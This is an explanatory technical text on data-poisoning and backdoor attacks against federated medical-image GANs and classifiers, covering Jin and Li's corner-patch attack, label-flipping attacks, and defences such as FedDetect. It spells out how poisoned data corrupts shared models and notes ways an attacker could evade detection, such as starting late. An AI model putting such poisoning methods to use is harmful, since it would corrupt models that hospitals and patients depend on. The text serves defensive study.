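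Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a malicious hospital also withholds its honest data. To measure that part, Malkani trained additional models without the attacking hospital. When Cleveland, which held 41 percent of the heart patients, attacked a federation that used the median, accuracy was about 19 points below normal, roughly the same as when Cleveland did not take part. The median had blocked nearly all of the attack's additional damage but could not replace the missing patients. On skin lesions, an attack by the largest centre caused a further loss of 3.8 points under the median, beyond the loss from its missing data, compared with 8.5 under plain averaging.

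Centred clipping without weights offered the best compromise in these tests. It barely reduced performance when all participants were honest, and it limited the additional damage to at most 2.9 points when the largest hospital attacked in the heart or skin-lesion federation. In the breast cancer federation, however, an attack by the largest region still caused 8.7 points of additional damage.

None of these runs tested a backdoor. In the grid attack on brain MRI, the trigger still worked on most patients when the server discarded extreme values before averaging.

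## How poisoned images at one hospital corrupt a federated GAN

In a federated classifier, the server averages the hospitals' copies of the network that learns the trigger and sends the result to every hospital. A GAN has two networks, a generator and a discriminator, and a federation may share only the generator. Each hospital then keeps its own discriminator, the only one of the two that receives patients' images. An attacker who can change only those images has to damage the shared generator through the local discriminator.

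Two papers from the University of British Columbia show that one hospital's poisoned images can corrupt a federated GAN. Jin and Li (2022), in *Backdoor Attack is A Devil in Federated GAN-based Medical Image Synthesis*, attacked a federation that generated skin lesion images. Jin and Li (2023), in *Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis*, extended the attack to chest X-rays and to generators that produce images for a given diagnosis. In both studies, one hospital out of four pasted the same small patch onto all of its training images, which made the shared generator useless to every hospital. Jin and Li call this a backdoor attack, although the damage appears without any trigger.

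### The objective of a conditional GAN

A conditional GAN receives a label, such as "pneumonia", together with the random numbers from which it builds an image. Its two networks train on the same objective with opposite aims:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x \mid c)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z \mid c))\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a real image, $c$ its label, $z$ the random numbers and $G(z \mid c)$ the generated image. $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an image is real, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many images. The discriminator is trained to raise the total, and the generator is trained to lower it. Only the second term depends on the generator, so the generator can lower the total only by producing images that the discriminator rates as more likely to be real.

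A discriminator that cannot tell real images from generated ones outputs 0.5 for every image, which makes the total $2\log 0.5$, or about −1.39. If it outputs 0.9 for real images and 0.1 for generated ones, the total rises to −0.21. The maximum is zero, reached when the discriminator outputs 1 for every real image and 0 for every generated one. Training programs reverse the sign and call the result the discriminator's loss, so a loss near zero means the discriminator almost never makes a mistake.

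A discriminator this good is a poor teacher. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, start from the formula for the best possible discriminator:

$$D^*(x) = \frac{P_r(x)}{P_r(x) + P_g(x)}$$

$P_r(x)$ and $P_g(x)$ measure how common the image $x$ is among real and generated images. If the two sets match perfectly, the best estimate is 0.5 for every image. If they do not overlap, it is 1 for every real image and 0 for every generated one. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that in this case there is a perfect discriminator whose estimate does not change when a generated image changes slightly. The generator learns by finding small changes that raise the estimate, so it cannot learn from such a discriminator.

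### Why the discriminators stay private

Jin and Li give each hospital its own generator and discriminator. In each round, every hospital receives the shared generator, trains the two networks against each other for one epoch using its own patients' images as the real examples, and uploads only the generator. The server averages the generators as in FedAvg; if four hospitals hold equal amounts of data, each generator has a weight of one quarter. Each discriminator stays at its hospital and continues training in the next round from where it stopped, now against the averaged generator.

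This design is meant to protect patients' privacy. Earlier research had shown that an outsider can sometimes use a network's gradients to reconstruct training images or work out whether a particular patient's image was used in training. The discriminator is the more exposed of the two networks because it trains directly on patients' images.

Keeping the discriminators private weakens security. The server can compare the four generators using any of the rules in the previous section, but it cannot examine the discriminator that learned the patch. It also cannot test a hospital's discriminator on clean images, which would probably reveal this attack at once.

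Jin and Li assume that each hospital trains on trusted hardware, which stops anyone from tampering with the software, the parameters or the reported losses. The attacker can therefore only poison the training data and cannot magnify model updates.

### From a patch to a damaged generator

Suppose hospital D pastes a white square into the bottom right corner of every chest X-ray it holds. It can leave the diagnoses unchanged, since the attack does not depend on false labels. At the start of a round, it receives a shared generator that produces X-rays without squares, because none of the other three hospitals' images contain one.

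Every real image at Hospital D now has the square and no generated image does, so the hospital's discriminator can tell them apart using one corner alone. In Jin and Li's 2022 experiment, the malicious discriminator's loss quickly approached zero at the start of training, while the losses at the honest hospitals fluctuated as usual.

A discriminator trained without poisoned images can also become this accurate if it trains long enough against a fixed generator. Arjovsky and Bottou trained a GAN for up to 25 epochs, froze its generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator reached perfect accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 training steps, even though the generated images already looked good. Ordinary GAN training avoids this by updating the two networks in turn, so that neither becomes much stronger than the other, but the patch upsets that balance even when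 the training schedule stays the same.

The generator then tries to improve against a discriminator that confidently rejects everything it draws. A discriminator produces a raw score $a$ and converts it to an estimate between 0 and 1 with $D = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. The slope of $\log(1-D)$ with respect to that score is $-D$. The signal that reaches the generator therefore shrinks in proportion to the estimate itself, and a generated image that gets an estimate of 0.001 produces a signal 500 times weaker than one that gets 0.5. Arjovsky and Bottou prove a general limit on the generator's gradient:

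$$\big\lVert \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G_\theta(z)))] \big\rVert < M\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}$$

In this formula, $\theta$ stands for the generator's parameters, $\epsilon$ measures how far the discriminator is from a perfect one, and $M$ is an upper bound on how strongly the generated images respond to changes in the parameters. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero, so does the gradient.

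Most GAN software avoids part of this problem by having the generator minimise $-\log D(G(z))$ instead. The slope with respect to the discriminator's logit is then $-(1-D)$, which stays close to $-1$ when the discriminator is confident that an image is fake.

| Estimate for a generated image | Signal with $\log(1-D)$ | Signal with $-\log D$ | Generator's loss with $-\log D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
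| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.30 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 6.91 |

A strong signal may not be useful, because it passes back through a discriminator that no longer responds to the lungs. The survey *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) describes the alternative loss as a partial fix that makes training less stable and more prone to oscillation. Arjovsky and Bottou also found that updates get worse under both losses as the discriminator improves.

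The choice of loss affects how we should explain the damage. Jin and Li write their equations with $\log(1-D)$ and say that the malicious hospital's generator receives no effective feedback. But receiving no feedback at all would slow training without ruining the images. The generator would not change, so Hospital D would upload the model it had been sent, and the average would move three quarters as far as it would have if all four hospitals had sent similar honest updates.

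Hospital D's generator must therefore be moving in harmful directions. Jin and Li also report that the malicious discriminator gives generated images a large loss and that the generator may diverge. The expression $\log(1-D)$ cannot exceed zero, so their program probably used $-\log D$, which has no upper limit. Large, erratic corrections to the generator would explain the damage better than missing corrections. Their optimiser, Adam, may also contribute, because it rescales gradients and can turn a weak, noisy signal into steps of nearly normal size.

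With four equal hospitals, averaging then puts a quarter of each harmful change into the shared generator, and all four start the next round from it. The honest hospitals can repair some of the damage during their own training. However, as the generated images get worse, the honest hospitals' discriminators also reject them more easily, so the corrections there may become less useful too. The attacker repeats this in each of 200 rounds without having to magnify the harmful changes.

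### Why the generator does not simply learn to draw the patch

A generator at hospital D could stop its discriminator from relying on the white square by adding one to every X-ray it generates. The discriminator would then have to use the lungs again to separate real images from generated ones. This might well happen if the attacker trained a GAN alone.

In a federation, the other three discriminators counteract hospital D's. None of their real images contains the square, so they treat it as a sure sign of a generated image, and averaging moves the generator back towards X-rays without squares. At the start of the next round, hospital D's discriminator can therefore still use the square to tell real images from generated ones. The attack exploits this conflict between discriminators, which the server cannot resolve because it never receives the discriminators.

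One of Jin and Li's results supports this explanation. They switched all the hospitals to a loss based on the Wasserstein distance, which keeps the corrections to the generator useful even when the discriminator easily tells real images from generated ones. The images recovered, but the generator also began to draw the patch in some of them.

The formula for the best discriminator also explains why the attacker patches every image. Suppose hospital D patches only a share $q$ of its X-rays, and the generator already draws perfectly realistic X-rays without patches. The best estimate for a generated image is then

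$$D^* = \frac{1-q}{2-q}$$

An ideal discriminator gives a realistic generated image without the patch a 0.5 probability of being real when no real images are patched. This falls to 0.33 if half of the real images have the patch and to 0.09 if nine tenths do, and it reaches zero only if all do. As long as some real X-rays have no patch, the discriminator still has to compare their lungs with those in the generated images, so the generator keeps learning. By contrast, poisoning 15 percent of a malicious hospital's scans was enough for the grid attack to backdoor a brain MRI classifier.

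A patch on every image is also much easier to find. Anyone at hospital D who opened a few files in the training folder would see it, and trusted hardware would not stop them from reporting it.

### The 2022 experiment on skin images

Jin and Li simulated four hospitals, each with 1,000 images from ISIC, a public collection of skin lesion photographs. They resized the images to 256 by 256 pixels. The generator was StyleGAN2-ADA, a modern design that makes detailed images, and the discriminator came from the older, simpler DCGAN. In this first study, the generator received only random numbers, without a diagnosis.

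One hospital, chosen at random, pasted the same 16-by-16 square of randomly coloured pixels into the bottom right corner of all its images. The square covered 256 of each image's 65,536 pixels, or 0.39 percent. After 200 rounds, Jin and Li used three measures to compare the shared generator's images with those from an unattacked federation.

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) passes real and generated images through a network trained on everyday photographs, and measures how far apart the two sets of extracted features are. If $\mu$ is the mean of the features and $\Sigma$ their covariance, which describes how they vary together, then

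$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

The kernel inception distance (KID) compares the same kind of features without reducing them to a mean and a covariance, and is more reliable for small collections of images. Both distances are lower when the generated images resemble the real ones. The inception score uses only the generated images and is higher when they contain recognisable and varied subjects.

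| Measure | Without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 121.76 | 393.86 |
| KID × 1,000 (lower is better) | 70.22 | 454.52 |
| Inception score (higher is better) | 2.58 | 1.48 |

FID more than tripled and KID rose more than sixfold, and Jin and Li describe the attacked generator's images as fully corrupted. The paper gives only one value for each setting, but an effect this large is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

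Even without the attack, the generator's images differed noticeably from real photographs (FID 122), perhaps because 4,000 images in total is a small training set for a GAN. FID values also depend on the number of images and on features extracted by a network that was not trained on skin images. They are useful for comparing the two columns of this table but not for comparing this generator with one trained on other data.

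### The 2023 experiments with diagnoses

The second study used conditional generators and two datasets. The skin dataset had 1,800 images of benign lesions and 1,497 of malignant ones. Three hospitals received 824 images each, and the fourth received 825. The chest dataset had 5,856 X-rays, either normal or showing pneumonia, and each hospital received 1,464. The rest of the setup matched the first study, with one malicious hospital among the four and 200 rounds of training.

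Jin and Li tried square patches 16, 32 and 64 pixels wide, which covered 0.39, 1.56 and 6.25 percent of the image. On the skin images, they again used random colours. On the greyscale X-rays, they used a white square in the bottom right corner, similar to the trigger in the running example.

They measured quality with LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) instead of FID and KID. LPIPS compares the activations that two images produce in a trained network, in this case AlexNet. Identical images score zero, and a higher score means the images look less alike. The table shows the results for the 32-pixel patch.

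| Generated images | LPIPS without attack | LPIPS with attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, benign | 0.6735 | 1.0373 | 54% |
| Skin, malignant | 0.7354 | 1.0337 | 41% |
| Chest, normal | 0.3748 | 0.6193 | 65% |
| Chest, pneumonia | 0.4158 | 0.6327 | 52% |

The attack damaged all four kinds of image, as one would expect if the attacker patched every image regardless of diagnosis. Jin and Li judged that the damaged images had lost essential information about the disease and were unsuitable for diagnosis.

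LPIPS is an awkward measure here because it was designed to compare pairs of images, such as a photograph and a compressed copy, and a newly generated mole has no original to match. Two real moles from different patients would also score well above zero. This may be why even the unattacked skin generator scored about 0.7, while chest X-rays, which all show the same anatomy in roughly the same position, scored lower. The increases in LPIPS are convincing because they appear in both datasets and match the visible damage, but they do not measure how much diagnostic information survived.

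### Diagnostic models trained on the generated images

A more practical way to measure the damage is to use the synthetic images as hospitals would. To simulate a hospital with too few images of its own, Jin and Li trained a diagnostic network, DenseNet121, on 1 to 500 real images per diagnosis, either alone or with 1,000 generated images per diagnosis. They repeated each training run five times and tested the trained networks on equal numbers of images from each diagnosis, so guessing would be right half the time.

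Synthetic images from an undamaged generator raised accuracy on skin images from 50 to 73 percent when the hospital had one real image per diagnosis. With 500 real images per diagnosis, synthetic images from a federation protected by FedDetect, Jin and Li's proposed defence, raised it from 73 to 80 percent. On chest X-rays, the benefit was clear only when the hospital had fewer than about 200 real images per diagnosis.

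The attacked generator's images had the opposite effect in most tests. On chest X-rays, a classifier trained on them did worse than all the others, including one trained only on the hospital's own images. On skin lesion images, this happened once the hospital had more than 200 real images per diagnosis. With fewer, adding the damaged images did not give the worst result, perhaps because they still differed slightly between benign and malignant lesions, and even a slight difference can help a classifier that has few real examples.

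Damaged synthetic images can therefore be worse than none. If a hospital has 500 real images per diagnosis and adds 1,000 synthetic ones, two-thirds of its training data is synthetic, so poor images can easily outnumber good ones. A person who looked at the poor images would probably notice the damage and discard them, but it might go unnoticed if an automated system generated the images and passed them straight to a training program.

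The size of the loss is less certain because the classifiers' test may have been too easy. The four hospitals together held all 5,856 images in the chest dataset, so unless the test X-rays came from somewhere else, the generator had already trained on them and could have reproduced parts of them in its synthetic images. That would make an undamaged generator look more useful than it is and exaggerate the harm done by the attack.

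### Patch size and the four identical hospitals

Larger patches did not consistently do more damage. The 32-pixel patch did the most damage on skin images, and the 64-pixel patch did the most on chest X-rays. Jin and Li explain that the patch affects the shared generator only indirectly, through a discriminator that stays at the malicious hospital. Once that discriminator can detect the patch in every image, a larger patch helps it little. The remaining differences may come from chance variation between GAN training runs, which can be considerable.

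It is therefore hard to weaken the attack by limiting the size of marks on the images. Even the smallest patch Jin and Li tried worked, and neither study tested how small a patch could be and still work.

A more serious limitation is how both studies divided the data. They randomly split a single collection of images among the four hospitals, and the second study states the assumption that all the hospitals' data come from the same distribution. The patch was therefore the only systematic difference between the hospitals. The attack's effects are easiest to see in such a federation, and the attacker is also easiest to identify, because only its discriminator behaves differently from the other three.

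At real hospitals, a discriminator trained on unpoisoned images could also learn a shortcut. If hospital C's scanner prints a logo in the corner of each image, or its X-rays are all slightly darker than other hospitals', its discriminator can use that difference to reject the shared generator's images, just as hospital D's uses the white square. A federated GAN might therefore produce poor images without an attacker, so a low discriminator loss would be weaker evidence of an attack than it was in Jin and Li's simulation.

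The experiments also tested only one federation size, in which the malicious hospital had a quarter of the weight in every average. In a federation of twenty, it would have a twentieth, and nineteen honest discriminators would be correcting the generator in every round. Because the attacker in this design cannot magnify an update, dilution could protect the generator, but the experiments don't show how large a federation would need to be.

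### Whether the attack is a backdoor

By the definitions used so far, this attack is untargeted poisoning. A doctor or researcher who asks the finished generator for an X-ray gets a ruined one without adding any patch to the request. No trigger switches the generator from normal to ruined output, and the attacker does not choose what the ruined images contain.

The American standards institute NIST (2025) makes the same distinction in its classification of attacks on machine learning, but calls untargeted poisoning "availability poisoning". NIST defines backdoors for classifiers, but the distinction also applies to generators. Jin and Li state that their goal is a shared generator that "can no longer generate fake medical images with high fidelity", which is a loss of availability.

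They had several reasons for calling it a backdoor attack. They took the method from backdoor attacks on classifiers, including a coloured patch that had already worked there. Both kinds of attack also work by making a network overfit a small pattern and neglect the rest of the image. Finally, they define a backdoor attack as one that embeds a backdoor in a model by poisoning its training data, and in their second paper they even use "backdoor" as another word for the trigger. By that definition, pasting a patch onto the training images is enough, whatever the final model does.

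The term arguably fits hospital D's discriminator better. This discriminator has learned to accept images that contain the square and reject those that do not, so pasting the square onto a generated X-ray would probably make the discriminator classify it as real, which is how a trigger usually works. But the discriminator stays at hospital D, and no one uses it after training. Its rule damages the shared model during training, but the shared model does not learn the rule.

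In *BAAAN*, Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020) trained GANs with a backdoor that makes them produce a different set of images when one of the random input numbers has a special value. FID on ordinary inputs stayed within about 2 percent of a clean model's, whereas in Jin and Li's attack it more than tripled. Papers also differ in what they call such attacks. *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, which covers generating CT images from MRI scans, calls its own corruption of training data "data poisoning".

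The name affects how a federation would test for the attack. Attack success rate doesn't apply here because there are no triggered inputs and no chosen output. A federation could find this attack by looking at a page of generated images, but the same check would miss Salem and colleagues' backdoor.

### Damage that average image quality conceals

*Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* (Shah and Ghosh, 2026) studies attackers who change only the labels of their training images. These attacks are neither backdoors nor untargeted poisoning, and they are harder to notice than attacks that ruin the generator. Suppose hospital D labels its pneumonia X-rays "normal". The images are genuine and of good quality, so the discriminator has no shortcut for telling real images from generated ones, and training proceeds as usual. But the shared generator learns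 to produce some "normal" X-rays that look like pneumonia.

They describe the images that the generator learns to produce for the target label $t$ as a mixture:

$$\tilde{P}_t = (1-\beta)\,P_t + \beta\,P_s, \qquad \beta = \frac{\alpha p r\,\Pi_s}{\Pi_t + \alpha p r\,\Pi_s}$$

$P_t$ and $P_s$ are the true distributions of images in the target class and the source class, and the attacker takes the mislabelled images from the source class. $\Pi_t$ and $\Pi_s$ are the shares of the data in each class, $\alpha$ is the fraction of malicious participants, and $p$ is the fraction of source images that they relabel. They weight the mislabelled images by a factor of $r$ in training, which has the same effect as including each one $r$ times.

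If both diagnoses are equally common and one hospital of four relabels all its pneumonia X-rays as normal, $\beta$ is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. About one in five "normal" X-rays from the shared generator would then show pneumonia. With $r = 5$, the share would be 56 percent. A hospital that trained a diagnostic model on these images would teach it to miss the disease, even though each image might look convincing.

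Shah and Ghosh tested the attack on everyday photographs and handwritten characters, with 50 participants. They made cats appear under the label "dog", and threes under the label for another digit. The table shows results on two datasets with fivefold weighting. Overall FID covers images from every class, while target FID covers only images generated for the attacked label.

| Malicious participants | FEMNIST, overall FID | FEMNIST, target FID | CIFAR-10, overall FID | CIFAR-10, target FID |
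|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 28.4 | 31.7 | 52.6 | 58.4 |
| 5 of 50 | 28.6 | 47.2 | 52.9 | 84.1 |
| 10 of 50 | 28.8 | 56.1 | 53.4 | 98.7 |
| 50 of 50 | 30.1 | 89.4 | 56.0 | 149.2 |

With five malicious participants, FID for the attacked class rose by almost half, while overall FID barely changed. Even when every participant was malicious, overall FID rose by only about 6 percent. Shah and Ghosh attribute this partly to averaging over many classes (62 in FEMNIST and ten in CIFAR-10). The damage might be easier to see in overall FID when there are only two diagnoses, as in the chest dataset.

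They also argue from their formula that the attack is inherently hard to detect. For small $\beta$, the generated target images move toward the source class in proportion to $\beta$, but their measured distance from the true target class should grow only with $\beta^2$. A weak attack would therefore do harm while leaving only a very small signal to detect.

Their own measurements do not fit the second part well. On FEMNIST, without the extra weighting, that distance jumped from 0.38 to 39.87 with the first five malicious participants, then fell to 22.97 with ten. A quadratic curve would have started almost flat. The estimates are evidently noisy, but the damage to the target class seems visible early when that class is measured separately.

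Their experiments appear to average the entire GAN, including the discriminator, so the size of the effect could differ in Jin and Li's design. In both designs, a federation with two diagnoses would need to calculate FID separately for each label to fix the measuring problem. The server has no real X-rays to compare with, so each hospital, including hospital D, would have to calculate FID using its own patients' images and report the results.

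## Detecting a poisoned participant in a federated GAN

The server never receives the discriminator that learned hospital D's white square, but it can ask each hospital for its generator's loss. The attack shows up in this loss, which is high when a hospital's discriminator rejects nearly all of the generator's images. In Jin and Li's defence, FedDetect, the server compares the hospitals' losses each round and gives less weight to a hospital whose loss stands out.

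### The algorithm

A hospital's work hardly changes. It trains its two networks for one epoch as before and uploads the generator together with the generator's loss. The server then does the following:

1. At the start, it gives each of the $N$ hospitals a weight of $1/N$ and a flag count of zero.
2. For the first ten rounds it only averages. This warm-up gives a malicious hospital's discriminator time to overfit the patch, so that its losses start to differ from the others.
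3. In every later round it runs an outlier detector, called an isolation forest, on the losses.
4. If the detector marks at least one hospital but fewer than half of them, the server adds one to each marked hospital's flag count $c_i$ and multiplies its weight by $d^{\,c_i}$, where $d$ is a constant below 1. Otherwise the weights stay as they are.
5. It rescales the weights to add up to one and averages the generators.

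Jin and Li set $d$ to 0.9 for skin images and 0.8 for chest X-rays. They argue that hospitals give up almost no privacy by reporting a loss.

### How an isolation forest scores a hospital

To score one hospital, an isolation forest draws a cut at a random point between the lowest and highest loss. It keeps the losses on that hospital's side of the cut and repeats the process until the hospital is alone. A loss far from the others usually needs only one cut, while a loss in the middle of a group needs several. The forest averages the number of cuts over many random attempts and converts this average, $\bar h$, into a score:

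$$s = 2^{-\bar{h}/c(n)}, \qquad c(n) = 2\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \cdots + \tfrac{1}{n-1}\right) - \frac{2(n-1)}{n}$$

The quantity $c(n)$ is a typical number of cuts needed to isolate one of $n$ points. A hospital that takes exactly $c(n)$ cuts to isolate has a score of 0.5, and one that takes fewer has a score closer to 1.

Because each hospital reports a single number, the server could calculate the average exactly instead of drawing random cuts. *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest* (2025) derived the formula, and Szalai and Horváth (2026), in *RIFT*, gave a shorter proof. If $\ell_1, \ldots, \ell_n$ are the losses in ascending order, the average for the $i$-th of them is

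$$\bar{h}_i = \sum_{k=1}^{i-1} \frac{\ell_{k+1} - \ell_k}{\ell_i - \ell_k} + \sum_{k=i+1}^{n} \frac{\ell_k - \ell_{k-1}}{\ell_k - \ell_i}$$

Each term is the gap between two neighbouring losses, divided by the distance from hospital $i$ to the far end of that gap.

The losses below are invented. In the first case, hospital D's discriminator gives generated images a 0.001 probability of being real, so the loss is 6.9 if the software uses the negative natural log of that probability. In the second case, hospital D's loss is only slightly higher than the other hospitals' losses.

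| Hospital | Loss, case 1 | Average cuts | Score | Loss, case 2 | Average cuts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 2.47 | 0.45 | 0.7 | 2.00 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.8 | 2.98 | 0.39 | 0.8 | 2.67 | 0.43 |
| C | 0.9 | 2.50 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 2.50 | 0.45 |
| D | 6.9 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 1.1 | 1.58 | 0.60 |

D is easy to detect in the first case because the first cut falls between 0.9 and 6.9 about 97 percent of the time, which isolates D immediately. No other hospital scores above 0.5.

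In the second case, the outcome depends on details that Jin and Li do not report. With a cutoff of 0.5, a common default, the forest marks both D and A. Because these are half of the four hospitals, the server changes nothing. With a cutoff of 0.55, the forest marks only D, and the server reduces D's weight. Some software replaces the sum in $c(n)$ with a logarithm, which lowers $c(4)$ from 2.17 to about 1.85. With that change, a cutoff of 0.5 also marks only D.

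The formula contains only ratios of distances, so dividing every loss by a hundred would leave all the scores unchanged, and a trivial difference can score as high as a large one. When the four hospitals' losses all differ, the exact formula always gives at least one hospital a score above 0.5, even if all four are honest and their losses agree to three decimal places.

### How flags reduce a hospital's weight

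The penalty grows with each flag. The first flag multiplies the weight by $d$, the second by $d^2$ and the third by $d^3$, so after $k$ flags the weight relative to an unflagged hospital is

$$d^{\,1+2+\cdots+k} = d^{\,k(k+1)/2}$$

For one flagged hospital among four of equal size, the share of the average is this number divided by itself plus three.

| Flags | Relative weight, $d=0.9$ | Share, $d=0.9$ | Share, $d=0.8$ |
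|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 23.1% | 21.1% |
| 2 | 0.73 | 19.5% | 14.6% |
| 3 | 0.53 | 15.0% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 0.21 | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.1% | under 0.001% |

An attacker flagged in every round after the warm-up has almost no influence by about round 20, which leaves the honest hospitals about 180 rounds to repair the generator. The defense would be much weaker against an attack that starts late. If hospital D patched its images only in the last three rounds, its generator would still make up 23, 20 and 15 percent of the average in those rounds. It is unknown whether three rounds are enough to ruin a finished generator.

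Suspects must make up fewer than half of the participants, so a federation of four can have only one suspect per round. Jin and Li included this rule because they assume that attackers are a minority, so a larger set of suspects must be a mistake. However, the rule can protect the attacker for a round if an honest hospital with a slightly unusual loss is also marked.

Flags never expire, so an honest hospital that the forest marks five times in 190 rounds keeps only a 6.4 percent share of the average for the rest of training, unless the other hospitals also collect flags. Small chance differences in flag counts also produce very large differences in weight. If the forest marks one honest hospital 15 times and another 20 times, the second has less than a ten-thousandth of the first one's weight, because the exponents are 120 and 210. Even without an attacker, repeated false alarms could leave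 the shared generator almost entirely dependent on the hospital with the fewest flags.

When an obvious attacker is present, honest hospitals avoid being penalised because the attacker is the only one flagged in each round. Jin and Li tested FedDetect only with such an attacker, so their results do not show how often the method penalises honest hospitals when nobody is attacking. Letting flags expire, or ignoring differences in loss below some fixed size, would probably make the method safer.

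### Comparison with other defences

Most defences for classifiers are unsuited to a federated GAN. Some need the training images, which the server does not have. Others reconstruct the trigger from the trained model, but Jin and Li found that the GAN diverged before there was a trigger to reconstruct. Unlearning methods remove the effect of poisoned examples by reversing the model's training, which is hard when two networks train against each other.

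FedDetect was compared with four other methods that could be adapted to a federated GAN. In fine-tuning, a hospital trains the finished generator for another 200 epochs on 500 clean images per diagnosis. Two methods alter the training images, one by flipping them horizontally at random and the other by rotating them up to 90 degrees in either direction. The fourth, robust learning rate, reverses the update for any parameter on which too few hospitals' updates agree in direction.

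Lower LPIPS is better. Averaged over three patch sizes and both diagnoses, FedDetect's LPIPS on skin images was 0.73, compared with 0.84 for fine-tuning, 0.85 for flipping and rotation together, and 1.00 for the robust learning rate. On X-rays, the averages were 0.41, 0.64, 0.65 and 0.79, in the same order. The table gives the individual results for the 32-pixel patch.

| Defence | Skin, benign | Skin, malignant | Chest, normal | Chest, pneumonia |
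|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.6735 | 0.7354 | 0.3748 | 0.4158 |
| Attack, no defence | 1.0373 | 1.0337 | 0.6193 | 0.6327 |
| FedDetect | 0.6496 | 0.7446 | 0.3874 | 0.4187 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.8791 | 0.5724 | 0.7071 | 0.6813 |
| Flipping | 0.9605 | 0.9454 | 0.6316 | 0.6346 |
| Rotation | 0.8347 | 0.8846 | 0.6926 | 0.7137 |
| Robust learning rate | 0.9875 | 0.9910 | 0.7911 | 0.7875 |

FedDetect came close to the unattacked generator in every column. On X-rays, the other four methods did no better than no defense, and the robust learning rate did much worse.

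FedDetect had the lowest LPIPS score in ten of the twelve combinations of diagnosis and patch size. Both exceptions were on malignant lesions. In one, with the smallest patch, rotation scored 0.8198 against FedDetect's 0.8602. In the other, a clear outlier, fine-tuning scored 0.5724, well below FedDetect and even below the unattacked generator, though it scored 0.8791 on benign lesions. Fine-tuning on so few images may have produced near-copies of them, which would lower LPIPS without making the generator useful. The result may also be chance, since the paper gives a single value for each setting.

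Rotation partly works, and geometry may explain why. If the software keeps the original frame, turning a 256-pixel image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees moves a 16-pixel corner patch fully out of view about 80 percent of the time. A 32-pixel patch disappears about 43 percent of the time, and part of a 64-pixel patch always stays visible. This fits the X-ray results, where rotation worked best against the smallest patch, with scores of 0.53 and 0.56, and Jin and Li could again make out the outline of a chest. The skin results do not follow this pattern. Flipping half of the images only moves the patch to the other corner, where hospital D's discriminator can still use it.

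The robust learning rate probably failed because honest hospitals' generators so often move the same parameter in different directions. If four hospitals each moved a parameter up or down at random, all four would agree only one time in eight. A threshold that required full agreement would then reverse the update for seven eighths of those parameters. Jin and Li did not test the median, Krum or FLAME, although all three need only the uploaded generators. FedDetect has beaten methods that mostly came from other settings, and it is unclear how it compares with the standard rules for combining updates.

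The diagnostic test gives more practical evidence. With FedDetect in place, synthetic images from the attacked federation helped a diagnostic classifier about as much as images from the unattacked federation, on both datasets. The test sets contained 600 skin images and 468 X-rays, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference of one or two percentage points.

### A loss that makes the patch less useful

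In their 2022 paper, Jin and Li also tried a defence that doesn't identify anyone. Every hospital replaces the usual GAN loss with one based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the generated images would have to move, on average, to turn into the real ones. The discriminator then outputs an unlimited score instead of a probability, and trains to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z}[D(G(z))] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\Big[\big(\lVert \nabla D(\hat{x}) \rVert - 1\big)^2\Big]$$

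The first two terms reward the discriminator for scoring real images above generated ones. The third, the gradient penalty, keeps the score's slope near 1 at images $\hat{x}$ blended from a real and a generated image, so the score cannot change much faster than the image does. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength.

This limits how much the discriminator can gain from the white square. If the square is $s$ pixels wide and changes each of its pixels by $\delta$, the distance between the images with and without it is $s\delta$. Changing every pixel of a 256-pixel-wide image by $\delta$ gives a distance of $256\delta$. A 16-pixel square can therefore shift the score by at most about a sixteenth as much as a change across the whole image can, and a 64-pixel square by about a quarter. The limit is approximate because the penalty discourages steep slopes but doesn't rule them out.

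When Jin and Li used the new loss alone, some generated images still contained the patch, and larger patches were more visible. Adding detection removed the patch from the generated images.

| Setting | FID | KID × 1,000 | Inception score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, original loss | 121.76 | 70.22 | 2.58 |
| Attack, no defence | 393.86 | 454.52 | 1.48 |
| Attack, detection only | 131.72 | 78.04 | 2.90 |
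| Attack, Wasserstein loss only | 110.40 | 62.09 | 2.85 |
| Attack, both | 102.53 | 54.67 | 2.88 |

The combined defence produced better images under attack than the original GAN did with no attacker, but this comparison does not rule out remaining damage, because the two federations trained differently. Jin and Li changed the loss, the optimiser and the layers that rescale the discriminator's internal values, and any of these changes could improve images on its own. The fair baseline would be a federation with the same changes and no attacker, which they do not report.

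The other comparisons are easier to interpret. With the original loss, detection brought FID to within ten points of the unattacked value. Some of that gap is expected because excluding hospital D also removes a quarter of the training images. With the Wasserstein loss, adding detection improved FID by another eight points and KID by 12 percent. The KID improvement fell to 9 percent with 32-pixel patches and 4 percent with 64-pixel patches.

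Combining the isolation forest with a Wasserstein discriminator raises a problem that the results do not settle. The discriminator can add the same constant to all its scores without affecting training, because the constant cancels in its objective. The constant remains in the generator's loss, $-\mathbb{E}_z[D(G(z))]$, so two honest hospitals could report very different losses for equally good generators, and the isolation forest might flag one of them. Comparing the gap between each hospital's average scores for real and generated images would avoid this.

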